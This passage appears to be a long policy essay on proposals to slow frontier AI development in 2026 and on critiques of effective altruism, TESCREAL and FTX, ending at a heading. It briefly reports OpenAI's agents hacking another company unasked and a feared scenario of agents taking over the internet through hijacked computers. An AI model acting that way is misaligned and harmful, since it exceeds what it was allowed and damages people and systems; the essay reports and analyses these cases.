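
On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve AI's capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the behaviour of OpenAI's agents had alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

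His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
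3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Companies would keep training new models during the slowdown. Amodei wants them to take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and he wants outsiders to confirm that they have.

He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive or attack anyone. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom assumed much the same in his 2026 models of when to launch a superintelligence.

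Like Kurzweil, Amodei is concerned about the harm delay can do. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he no longer trusts people to fix AI's problems as they come up while it improves at its present speed. Kurzweil also worried that whoever paused would fall behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would address this by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and protecting American models from theft, so that democratic countries can slow down without losing their lead.

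That lead may be only about four months. To gain a year or two, the democracies would need a much bigger lead or China's agreement.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* raises two further problems with the third step. Amodei wants to work up from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a possible full pause, with a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement as one of the stages in between. He compares this limit to the Cold War agreements that capped nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where a model is training its successor looks from the outside like one where a model is answering users' questions. Inspectors would have to work inside Chinese laboratories as well as American ones.

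The other problem is what would lead China to agree. Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modelled a two-player race, including a case in which the leader pauses and the laggard uses the time to catch up. In their model, the laggard stops doing this when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. Evidence that persuaded Chinese officials of the danger might therefore achieve more than export controls, but Amodei wrote much more about chips than about sharing such evidence.

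### Rivals agree and governments refuse

Altman endorsed the essay on the day it appeared and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. The next day he said that companies didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI had already paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly on hold. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis also agreed that the pace should be slower. OpenAI's promise is good evidence for the Race to the Top, since Anthropic's main rival committed to the same safety measure within hours.

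The venture capitalist David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, questioned Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) was willing to assume that Amodei was sincere but thought it a mistake to let the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and it didn't postpone the sale.

Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that whoever wins AI wins. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

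On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all. The companies also agreed to meet and set common standards. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord took up much of Amodei's first step and a little of his second, but not his request to slow down.

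### What the companies had done by December

Amodei's first step has progressed the most. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

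Amodei had compared such evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, answers that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish what it finds, which may embarrass a company, but it can't fine Anthropic or stop a training run.

There has been much less progress on the third step. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), but the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised.

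On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, which proposes a law to govern the leading companies. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on recursive self-improvement and a way to control the overall pace of progress. To limit self-improvement, he suggests a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei also wants states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, although a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law.

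Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at the 14-day wait. He supposed that a point of no return was six generations of Anthropic's models away and that all progress would stop during each wait, in which case the rule would delay that point by 84 days. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model. The last column of this table assumes that research with the previous model goes 85% as fast.

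| Wait after each new model | Total delay if progress stops | Total delay if the previous model keeps helping |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 13 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 54 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 81 days |

On Häggström's assumptions, the proposed law would gain close to a year or more, compared with the year or two that Amodei wants. On more realistic assumptions, even a 90-day wait would gain less than three months, and Anthropic's single six-week postponement would gain more time than six 14-day waits. But a wait also gives people a chance to discover that a model is misaligned before it helps to design its successor, and even a short wait would be worthwhile if two weeks of testing revealed such a fault.

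### Pacing, halting and stopping alone

Amodei still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise, but because it dropped its earlier commitment, outsiders have to take his word for it.

| | Full speed | Pacing | MIRI's proposed halt |
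|---|---|---|---|
| Training of stronger models | Continues | Continues, with waits and outside checks | Stops well below the level of today's best models |
| Who has to agree | Nobody | Leading companies, then governments | The United States and China, then other countries |
| Succeeds if | People can repair each failure in time | A little more time is enough for alignment | Countries can enforce it for decades |

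Häggström compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but after the second essay he revised the figure to 85. He wants the car to stop. The comparison is fair if the danger is as close and as final as he believes. But if another company will continue and put the same people at risk, one company's decision to slow down or stop may not protect them.

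Rationalists argued over this in November. Scott Alexander, who puts his p(doom) at 25%, supports a global pause but objected to a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters say that a company, employee or country that fears superintelligence should stop working towards it even if nobody else stops. Alexander thinks that a global pause is unlikely and that much of humanity's chance of survival therefore depends on how well companies handle alignment without one. He argues that they would handle it worse if everyone who took the danger seriously had left.

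In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz accepts that people must also prepare for a world without a pause, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason to continue, and that resignations like Coxon's draw attention to the danger. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found it "incredibly wild" to bet on solving alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

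Much of this disagreement comes from different estimates of the danger. Suppose a wave of resignations would raise the chance of a global pause from 10% to 20%, and that humanity would have an 85% chance of surviving with a pause. Suppose also that, without a pause, the loss of careful staff would lower the chance of survival by two percentage points.

| Chance of survival without a pause | Overall chance if staff stay | Overall chance if they resign |
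|---|---|---|
| 75% | 76% | 75.4% |
| 10% | 17.5% | 23.4% |

An optimist about alignment should slightly prefer that the staff stay, while a pessimist has a strong reason to want them to resign. The optimist should also favor resignation if it made a pause slightly more likely than assumed here, so both sides need better evidence about what resignations achieve.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, sees working at Anthropic as a matter of integrity. She called Carlsmith a sellout for joining the company, and in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* she said that nobody who works there can be serious about safety. That claim is hard to reconcile with the example of Hubinger, who stated the danger more bluntly than most outsiders do and kept his job there.

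### Whether effective altruism is too close to the industry

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. The same day, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. He wants humanists to take the lead instead.

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. In February 2026, when the company was worth $380 billion, Transformer calculated that these pledges came to about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever given away. Before the listing, people expected a valuation above $2 trillion. At that price, the pledges would be worth about $200 billion if the founders still hold the same share. Charities that hope to receive some of this money have a reason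 not to offend Anthropic, and they would lose out if a halt made its shares worthless.

In September, Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, made the narrower claim that Moskovitz's wealth from Anthropic helps pay for METR, which evaluates Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz replied that all his Anthropic shares are in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger said the shares didn't go to Coefficient Giving. METR takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

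Moskovitz's reply answers the suspicion that he is enriching himself. But a foundation can have a conflict of interest even if nobody profits personally, because a fall in Anthropic's value would leave it with less to give. *Forbes* has estimated the foundation's stake at up to 0.8% of the company, which would have been worth more than $7 billion in May. METR's published work so far doesn't look like that of an evaluator beholden to Anthropic. In October, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low but sharply criticised the methods Anthropic had used to reach that conclusion.

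Ten days before Williams wrote, Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism had answered the movement's critics amid attacks from the Trump administration. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he said that people sometimes misinterpret the movement's unusual ideas and that it could explain them better. Others at an EA conference in New York stressed that members interpret its values differently, but none of these responses addressed the financial ties.

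The dispute over SURA is a better answer to Williams. Alexander complained that support for stopping unilaterally had become the consensus among rationalists and effective altruists, and Mowshowitz denied that it was a consensus. They could not have had that argument in a movement whose members all deferred to Anthropic. Effective altruists' money also helped build MIRI, the industry's most determined opponent, although the Open Philanthropy grants mentioned earlier predate MIRI's campaign for a worldwide halt.

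## Critics who treat the four as one movement

Williams objected to effective altruism's ties to one industry. Other critics go further and treat effective altruism, longtermism, rationalism and belief in the Singularity as a single movement. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that this movement is driving the race to build AGI, while the Trump administration accuses it of holding American AI back.

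### Seven ideologies in one acronym

Gebru is a computer scientist who says Google fired her for raising concerns about language models. She later founded DAIR, a research institute. Torres is a philosopher who belonged to the longtermist community for years before deciding its ideas were dangerous. Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and published their full case in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Besides the four frameworks, the acronym covers transhumanism, Extropianism and modern cosmism. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human abilities far beyond their present limits. Cosmists, such as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, also hope to settle space and eventually re-engineer the universe.

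In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that they and Gebru needed the acronym because their draft had become unmanageable. They couldn't get to their argument while listing every important person's ties to the different movements. Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects the Singularity and helped to found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

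These critics use the acronym TESCREAL to make several claims that need different kinds of evidence. The easiest claim to confirm is that the movements share people and history, since the Extropian email list, LessWrong and a handful of donors connect most of them. According to Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the investor Marc Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile for a while. But the group is not as close-knit as the acronym suggests. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong said he had never met a cosmist. James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh called the concept a conspiracy theory that joins philosophies whose principles contradict each other.

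Brennan gives a more careful reply in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with links to effective altruism. Brennan agrees that the concept explains something to outsiders. Yudkowsky and Andreessen want opposite things done about AI, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will strongly shape the future, and that our descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would think the two parties agreed on most things, such as choosing leaders by voting.

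Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these ideas as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting anyone to become posthuman. Shared friends and meeting places help explain how ideas spread, but we would have to survey the members to find out how often the same person holds several of these beliefs.

### Descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres also claim that the movements descend from eugenics. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* states their thesis that the drive to build AGI is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that racism, ableism and similar attitudes remain widespread among the people behind that drive.

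Early eugenicists tried to change the population over many generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. Torres calls this the first wave of eugenics. The second wave began when genetic engineering raised the prospect of altering people's traits directly, within one generation. Transhumanism connects the two, because the biologist Julian Huxley, a leading member of the British Eugenics Society, promoted it long before the modern movement existed. Globaia, which publishes a guide to the paper's terms, dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s.

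This history holds for transhumanism but much less so for effective altruism, which has other sources. One is Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine. Another is development economics, where Michael Kremer, Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee won a Nobel prize in 2019 for pioneering the use of randomised trials to find out which anti-poverty programmes work. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Σίλικον Βάλεϊ* (2026) reports the economist Elizabeth Scharpf's complaint that Silicon Valley has taken credit for these ideas. If she is right about their origin, the charity research at the centre of early effective altruism owes little to transhumanism.

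Intellectual descent also doesn't show what people believe now. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also devised the statistical methods of correlation and regression, and researchers who use them today aren't endorsing his views on breeding. Gebru and Torres therefore need evidence that the attitudes survived, and they offer some. They found that leading longtermists had approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is notorious for his claims about race and intelligence, and that people in these communities talk a lot about IQ. In 1996 Bostrom wrote to the Extropian list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023, when the message was about to become public, and the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned what he had written.

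Brennan's reply concentrates on Torres's other arguments and doesn't address this evidence, which shows that some influential people held or tolerated racist ideas. But Torres described one early article as a catalogue of the more shocking examples, and examples selected that way can't show how common such views are.

Gebru and Torres then connect these attitudes to AI systems that harm marginalised groups. Gebru's earlier research suggests a simpler cause. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested commercial programs that judged from a photograph whether someone was male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Nobody was trying to build AGI with these narrow programs. Developers can evidently produce discriminatory systems through unrepresentative data and poor testing, whatever they think about superintelligence.

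In *Disabling Intelligences*, Quinn (2026) praises a book of the same name that applies the critique of eugenics to both AI hype and AI doomerism. The philosopher Seth Lazar, by contrast, has called the TESCREAL concept "highly polemical" and said it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that whether something is polemical depends on who is judging it.

### A shared utopia and the race to AGI

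According to Torres, accelerationists and people who fear extinction want nearly the same future, in which people become digital, live forever and settle space. The two camps differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Gebru calls the promised utopia and the feared apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". Her example is Elon Musk, who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and launched his own AI company the same year.

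The critics are partly right, since Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both hope for a future with extraordinary technology. But people who want the same future can still have reason to oppose each other if they disagree about the risks. Suppose two people value a successful superintelligence at 100, life without one at 40 and extinction at 0. The person who puts the risk of extinction from building it at 5% expects a value of 95, so they should go ahead. The person who puts the risk at 95% expects a value of 5, so they should try to stop it. Many effective altruists also pay for bednets without any utopia in mind.

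Torres also agrees with some of the people the acronym is meant to criticise. On whether to build AGI, Torres is much closer to Yudkowsky than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, but condemns Yudkowsky for backing a treaty that would allow military strikes. Brennan doesn't see how governments could enforce Torres's moratorium without a similar threat.

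Gebru and Torres hold these ideologies responsible for the race to build AGI. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that they think believers and their money started the race, not that everyone in it is a believer. The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic supports this claim. But researchers had wanted to build machines with human-level intelligence since the 1950s, long before any of these movements existed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods that finally worked, were outside the movements at the time, as Gebru herself says. Google, Microsoft and Chinese companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to compete. Believers therefore probably helped to start the race early and to choose who led it, but it would probably continue even if they all changed their minds.

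### Present harms

The paper's last main claim is that talk of utopia and extinction distracts from the people AI companies are already harming. Jaiswal lists exploited workers, misled users and the environmental damage from training large models. Gebru recalls that when CNN asked Hinton about her concerns, he treated them as tiny compared with his own.

Gebru and Torres also object to the goal of AGI itself. Engineers can test a product against its purpose, but nobody can design adequate tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. They recommend "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. Their argument about testing looks stronger now than in 2024, because OpenAI's agents have since hacked another company without being asked. It also resembles MIRI's argument that developers can't reproduce in advance the conditions in which a superintelligence would have to be safe.

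The evidence is less favourable to the critics' claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from immediate harms. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading that AI might cause a catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about bias, misinformation and other immediate harms, which still concerned them more. The experiments are good evidence about the public but provide little evidence about a company or legislature that has time to deal with only one problem.

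Brennan thinks the disagreement is mostly about facts. If AI might kill everyone within thirty years, it deserves a lot of attention on almost any moral view, including one that counts only people alive today. Longtermism could make other present problems more urgent too. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change leads to human extinction at one in a thousand, and Brennan suggests that a longtermist with no larger dangers to worry about should seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes.

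### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The administration's campaign began within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, DataRepublican recalls that right-wing users of X suspected an organised campaign behind the calls for a slowdown, began tracing the money and repeatedly traced it to effective altruism. Conservatives had made similar attacks before. In September 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* quoted a former defence official who accused Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, of placing people who shared his "AI-doomerism worldview" in government. RAND replied that it studies both the opportunities and the threats of AI, and that it does not approach AI in terms of existential threat.

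In mid-September 2026 the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" over a picture of Trump saluting. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks said that groups linked to effective altruism formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose regulations would handicap the United States (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to strong-arm the military (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). His department had been feuding with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

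The following week a memo began to circulate in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work there. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and called Dario Amodei, his sister and her husband "The Anthropic knot". The adviser also accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and perhaps machines over Americans.

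Each of these accusations distorts something effective altruists believe. They give foreigners equal moral weight, and donations usually go further in poor countries. Singer cites GiveWell's estimate that more than $2.6 billion given to its recommended charities will save over 340,000 lives. That is about $7,600 per life, far less than American safety rules usually cost per life saved. Only strong longtermists let future people outweigh the living in most important decisions.

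The line about shrimp comes from the movement's concern for farmed animals. The research group Rethink Priorities has estimated how much pleasure and pain different species can feel. DataRepublican reads its figures as making one human equal to three chickens or 32 shrimp, but concedes that the group warns against treating them as ratios of worth. GiveWell directs far more money to saving human lives than the Animal Welfare Fund gives to animals, so the movement's spending doesn't suggest that it puts shrimp before families.

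Sacks is right that money from effective altruists supports many of the groups that want stricter rules. Some of the funding is hard to trace. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* describes a group called Irreplaceable, which pays organisers of student protests $2,000 a week and doesn't disclose its donors. One of its strategists also works for the Center for AI Safety, which effective altruists have funded.

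Readers should know who funds a campaign, but that doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous. Like the argument from eugenics, Sacks's argument is weak because it judges a belief by its origin. It also doesn't explain why Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. In *AI #189*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the attacks ad hominem and thought they were meant to make AI safety a partisan issue. If so, they hadn't obviously worked by late September. Forlini cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

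The administration also argues that a slower America would lose the AI race to China. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives and deserves a proper answer, which Amodei tried to give with his proposals on chips and treaties.

Singer at first took the Defense Department's post for satire. He asked how an administration that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness, and he pointed to effective altruism's record on poverty and animal suffering. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism saw the attention as a chance to explain the movement to newly curious people. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, told AFP (in a report carried by Khaleej Times) that it is good for the movement to have no leader, though this means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

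### Whether the movements sped AI up or slowed it down

| | Gebru and Torres | The Trump administration and its allies |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the movements on AI | They drive the race to AGI | They slow America down and help China |
| Who suffers | Workers and marginalised groups | American citizens and families |
| Danger of extinction | A distraction from present harms | A hoax |
| What to build | Limited systems for defined tasks | More powerful AI, faster |

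Critics on the left and right also use some of the same insults. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism*, a right-wing attack from September 2026, calls the movement a "secular cult" and says its way of valuing minds comes close to eugenics. Gebru and Torres had made both comparisons years earlier. Both sides also cite Singer's view that parents should be allowed to end the lives of some severely disabled newborns. He argued for it in a 1985 book, long before effective altruism existed, and effective altruists don't have to accept it.

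The two critiques can both be partly right about AI's speed because they compare the present with different alternatives. Suppose people who worry about superintelligence brought powerful AI forward by two years by helping to start new companies, and now delay it by three months through regulation and voluntary pauses. They have sped AI up by 21 months compared with a world in which their movement never existed, but slowed it by three months compared with a world in which the same companies exist and nobody worries about superintelligence.

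*The Economist* takes the first view in an October 2026 leader, which Hindustan Times republished as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. It notes that effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic so that people who understood the danger would control the technology, and that the added competition has probably sped up progress. The known delays, a few weeks each at OpenAI and Anthropic, are tiny by comparison. On the evidence so far, Gebru and Torres are probably closer to the truth about what the movements have done, but the administration is right about what many members now want.

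### Moral arithmetic and unaccountable power

*The Economist* criticised effective altruism without merging it with the other movements. Its editorial praises the movement's charitable work and repeated success in predicting AI's rapid progress, but warns that its calculations can lead to repugnant conclusions. Adding up the interests of trillions of possible people involves enormous margins of error. Extinction is also so bad in these calculations that a small chance of it outweighs anything happening to people today.

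One of its examples is a well-known puzzle about population. Eight billion people whose lives are each worth 100 units of wellbeing have a total of 800 billion units. Ten trillion people whose lives are barely worth living, at 0.1 units each, have a total of a trillion, so anyone who only maximises the total has to prefer the second world. *The Economist* thinks an argument with such a result must contain a hidden mistake. MacAskill, Ord and 27 other scholars had argued in 2021 that this result alone isn't enough to reject a theory, partly because the known alternatives also have unwelcome results.

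In Mounk's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, MacAskill replies more broadly that people confuse effective altruism with more controversial ideas such as utilitarianism. His definition leaves room for other moral views, but many members reason much as utilitarians do, and margins of error are a problem for anyone who compares a grant for alignment research with a bednet. Karnofsky's 2011 method of giving less weight to less certain estimates is a better answer, because it stops an option from ranking first just because a wild guess put its value high.

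Brennan describes how members handle the more alarming conclusions. They talk of "getting off the crazy train", which means accepting the first few steps of an argument but abandoning it before it recommends something monstrous. Brennan admits that nobody has a good rule for where to stop. However, a rough calculation gives a reason to stop before the worst conclusions. If an atrocity is justified in one case in a million, and people wrongly talk themselves into committing one in one case in a thousand, then someone who becomes convinced is wrong about 99.9% of the time. Even a strict utilitarian should therefore follow a firm rule against atrocities.

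Conservatives often object to the movement's impartiality. Pirate Wires' *misanthropic altruism* (2026) observes that your daughter's smile is dearer to you than a stranger's, and accuses effective altruists of treating this preference as an evolutionary defect. Some may, but a person can choose charities impartially and still favor their own family. People who take the movement's best-known pledge promise 10% of their income, which leaves the other 90% for family, friends and anything else.

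The Hindustan Times editorial ends with the fear that effective altruists will come to control AI and that many in Silicon Valley believe only they can be trusted with it. It notes that Lenin also thought intellectuals understood the workers' interests better than the workers did. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, made the same comparison more harshly. In ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), he says that the old vanguard claimed special knowledge of history's inevitable course, that the new one claims the same about humanity's probable course, and that both conclude that an enlightened few should restrict everyone else.

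Hoeijmakers's point that the movement has no leader doesn't answer this criticism, because a few people can hold great power through companies and foundations. Independent evaluators and international inspections would address it better, since they would take some control away from developers. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have decided for themselves how much control to give up.

### The FTX fraud

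Sam Bankman-Fried was once the best example of "earning to give", the idea that an altruist can take a high-paying job and donate the income. His FTX Future Fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in 2022, according to Townhall's *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (2026). His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November because he had secretly let his trading firm use customers' deposits. About $8 billion was missing, although the bankruptcy estate later recovered much of it. A court sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

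Townhall recalls that when a journalist asked Sam Bankman-Fried in November 2022 whether his talk of ethics had been largely for show, he answered "Yeah." The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* takes this as an admission that he used altruism to make a scramble for wealth look noble. It argues that the movement, and longtermism above all, gives rich people a "moral permission structure" by treating the fortunes they make today as a step towards a better future, though it grants that this isn't true of everyone involved.

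If Bankman-Fried was telling the truth, he is poor evidence of where effective altruist ethics leads, because he didn't believe in it. But it would also mean the movement failed to recognise that one of its most celebrated members was a fraud, which is a serious failure for people who pride themselves on weighing evidence. *Time* reported in 2023 that several of its leaders had heard warnings about his conduct years earlier, after colleagues quit his trading firm.

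If Bankman-Fried was sincere, his case is worse for the ethics he professed. In a March 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to keep playing. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, so ten rounds raise it by about 22%, but the chance that anything still exists after them is only about one in 840. Someone who reasons this way may well be willing to take similar risks with other people's savings.

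Effective altruists reply that their principles forbade what he did. Brennan says members universally condemned the fraud, and that 80,000 Hours has consistently advised people against taking harmful jobs. Two months before the collapse, Karnofsky published an essay warning that maximising any single idea of the good is dangerous, and that the movement depended on its members' moderation and ordinary decency. The essay is evidence that people inside the movement understood the problem and were relying on good character to contain it.

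Many other charities have accepted money from people who turned out to be criminals. Effective altruism had a particular responsibility here because its leaders encouraged the young Bankman-Fried to get rich and then held him up as a model. Effective Ventures, then the parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return donations from FTX.

### The comparison with religion

Gebru calls these movements a secular religion that suits billionaires, because they can follow it by trying to save humanity instead of giving up their wealth or treating their workers better. Believers expect either a paradise or an apocalypse, and they think they will decide which one comes. Conservatives prefer the word "cult". The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* supports that label with stories about group houses and leaders' privileges. It also mentions that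 the Centre for Effective Altruism bought a fifteenth-century manor near Oxford for £15 million, and calculates that the money could have saved 3,458 lives through malaria prevention. The centre could sell the house again, so the purchase price overstates what charity lost, but a movement that calculates the cost of saving a life so exactly should have expected the comparison.

Brennan gladly accepts part of the comparison to religion, noting that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933. If a community working for a better future counts as a religion, Brennan supports religion in that sense. Brennan adds that Torres also has a utopia, without economic growth or attempts to control nature, and asks what would happen there to premature babies who need intensive care.

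A cult usually has a leader whom members can't contradict, but people in these movements have publicly contradicted their most famous figures in disputes over halting AI. Kokotajlo's group has also published its predictions in measurable form, graded them, and moved its dates later and then earlier as the evidence changed. That record is more encouraging than a changed date alone, because religious groups have also changed their dates when the world failed to end, as the followers of the American preacher William Miller did in the 1840s.

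The comparison with religion is most useful as a warning that people who believe they are saving the world may excuse too much in themselves and their friends, as the FTX case suggests. Torres left longtermism partly for this reason, after reading about utopian movements that turned violent. But a belief can satisfy a religious need and still be true, so the resemblance doesn't show how dangerous AI is.

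### Replacing humanity

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has criticised utilitarians on the grounds that they might accept AI replacing humans. His centre organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, so he takes the danger seriously.

He objects to the argument that if only total happiness matters, and digital minds could produce more of it from the same energy, then every star that supports humans is partly wasted. Bostrom's 2003 estimates imply that the same starlight could support more than a thousand trillion times as many simulated people as biological ones. On those figures, a strict utilitarian should prefer a universe with no biological humans, provided the digital minds were conscious and happy.

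In 2021, Carl Shulman and Bostrom suggested a compromise in which digital minds would receive 99.99% of all resources and humans would keep 0.01%. By utilitarian standards, this would be about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything, and humans would still have about a billion stars in the part of the universe Bostrom considered in 2003. Someone even slightly unsure about utilitarianism should be glad to accept. A utilitarian with no doubts would still want digital minds to have the last billion stars, so the reply works only for people who take other moral views seriously. But utilitarians have a strong reason of their own not to do anything irreversible, because nobody knows yet whether digital minds would be conscious. If they weren't, replacing humans with them would leave no happiness at all.

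People can also reach this conclusion without being utilitarians. In a 2017 essay called "The Merge", Sam Altman wrote that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. He reasoned that two species competing for dominance would come into conflict. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that merging, his hopeful scenario, would also end our species, because in its fullest form everyone becomes a digital mind. Kurzweil would call the same event the next stage of human civilisation. He and the critic disagree about whether an uploaded mind is the same person as the original, and anyone who thinks it is only a copy should count each upload that destroys the original as a death.

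## What surveys and a forecasting experiment show about members' beliefs

The critics' acronym suggests that people who hold one of these beliefs tend to hold the others, and surveys can partly test this. The effective altruism and LessWrong communities both survey their members regularly. There seems to be no comparable survey of Singularitarians, so the best evidence about who shares their forecast is a question in the LessWrong survey.

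### Who answers the surveys

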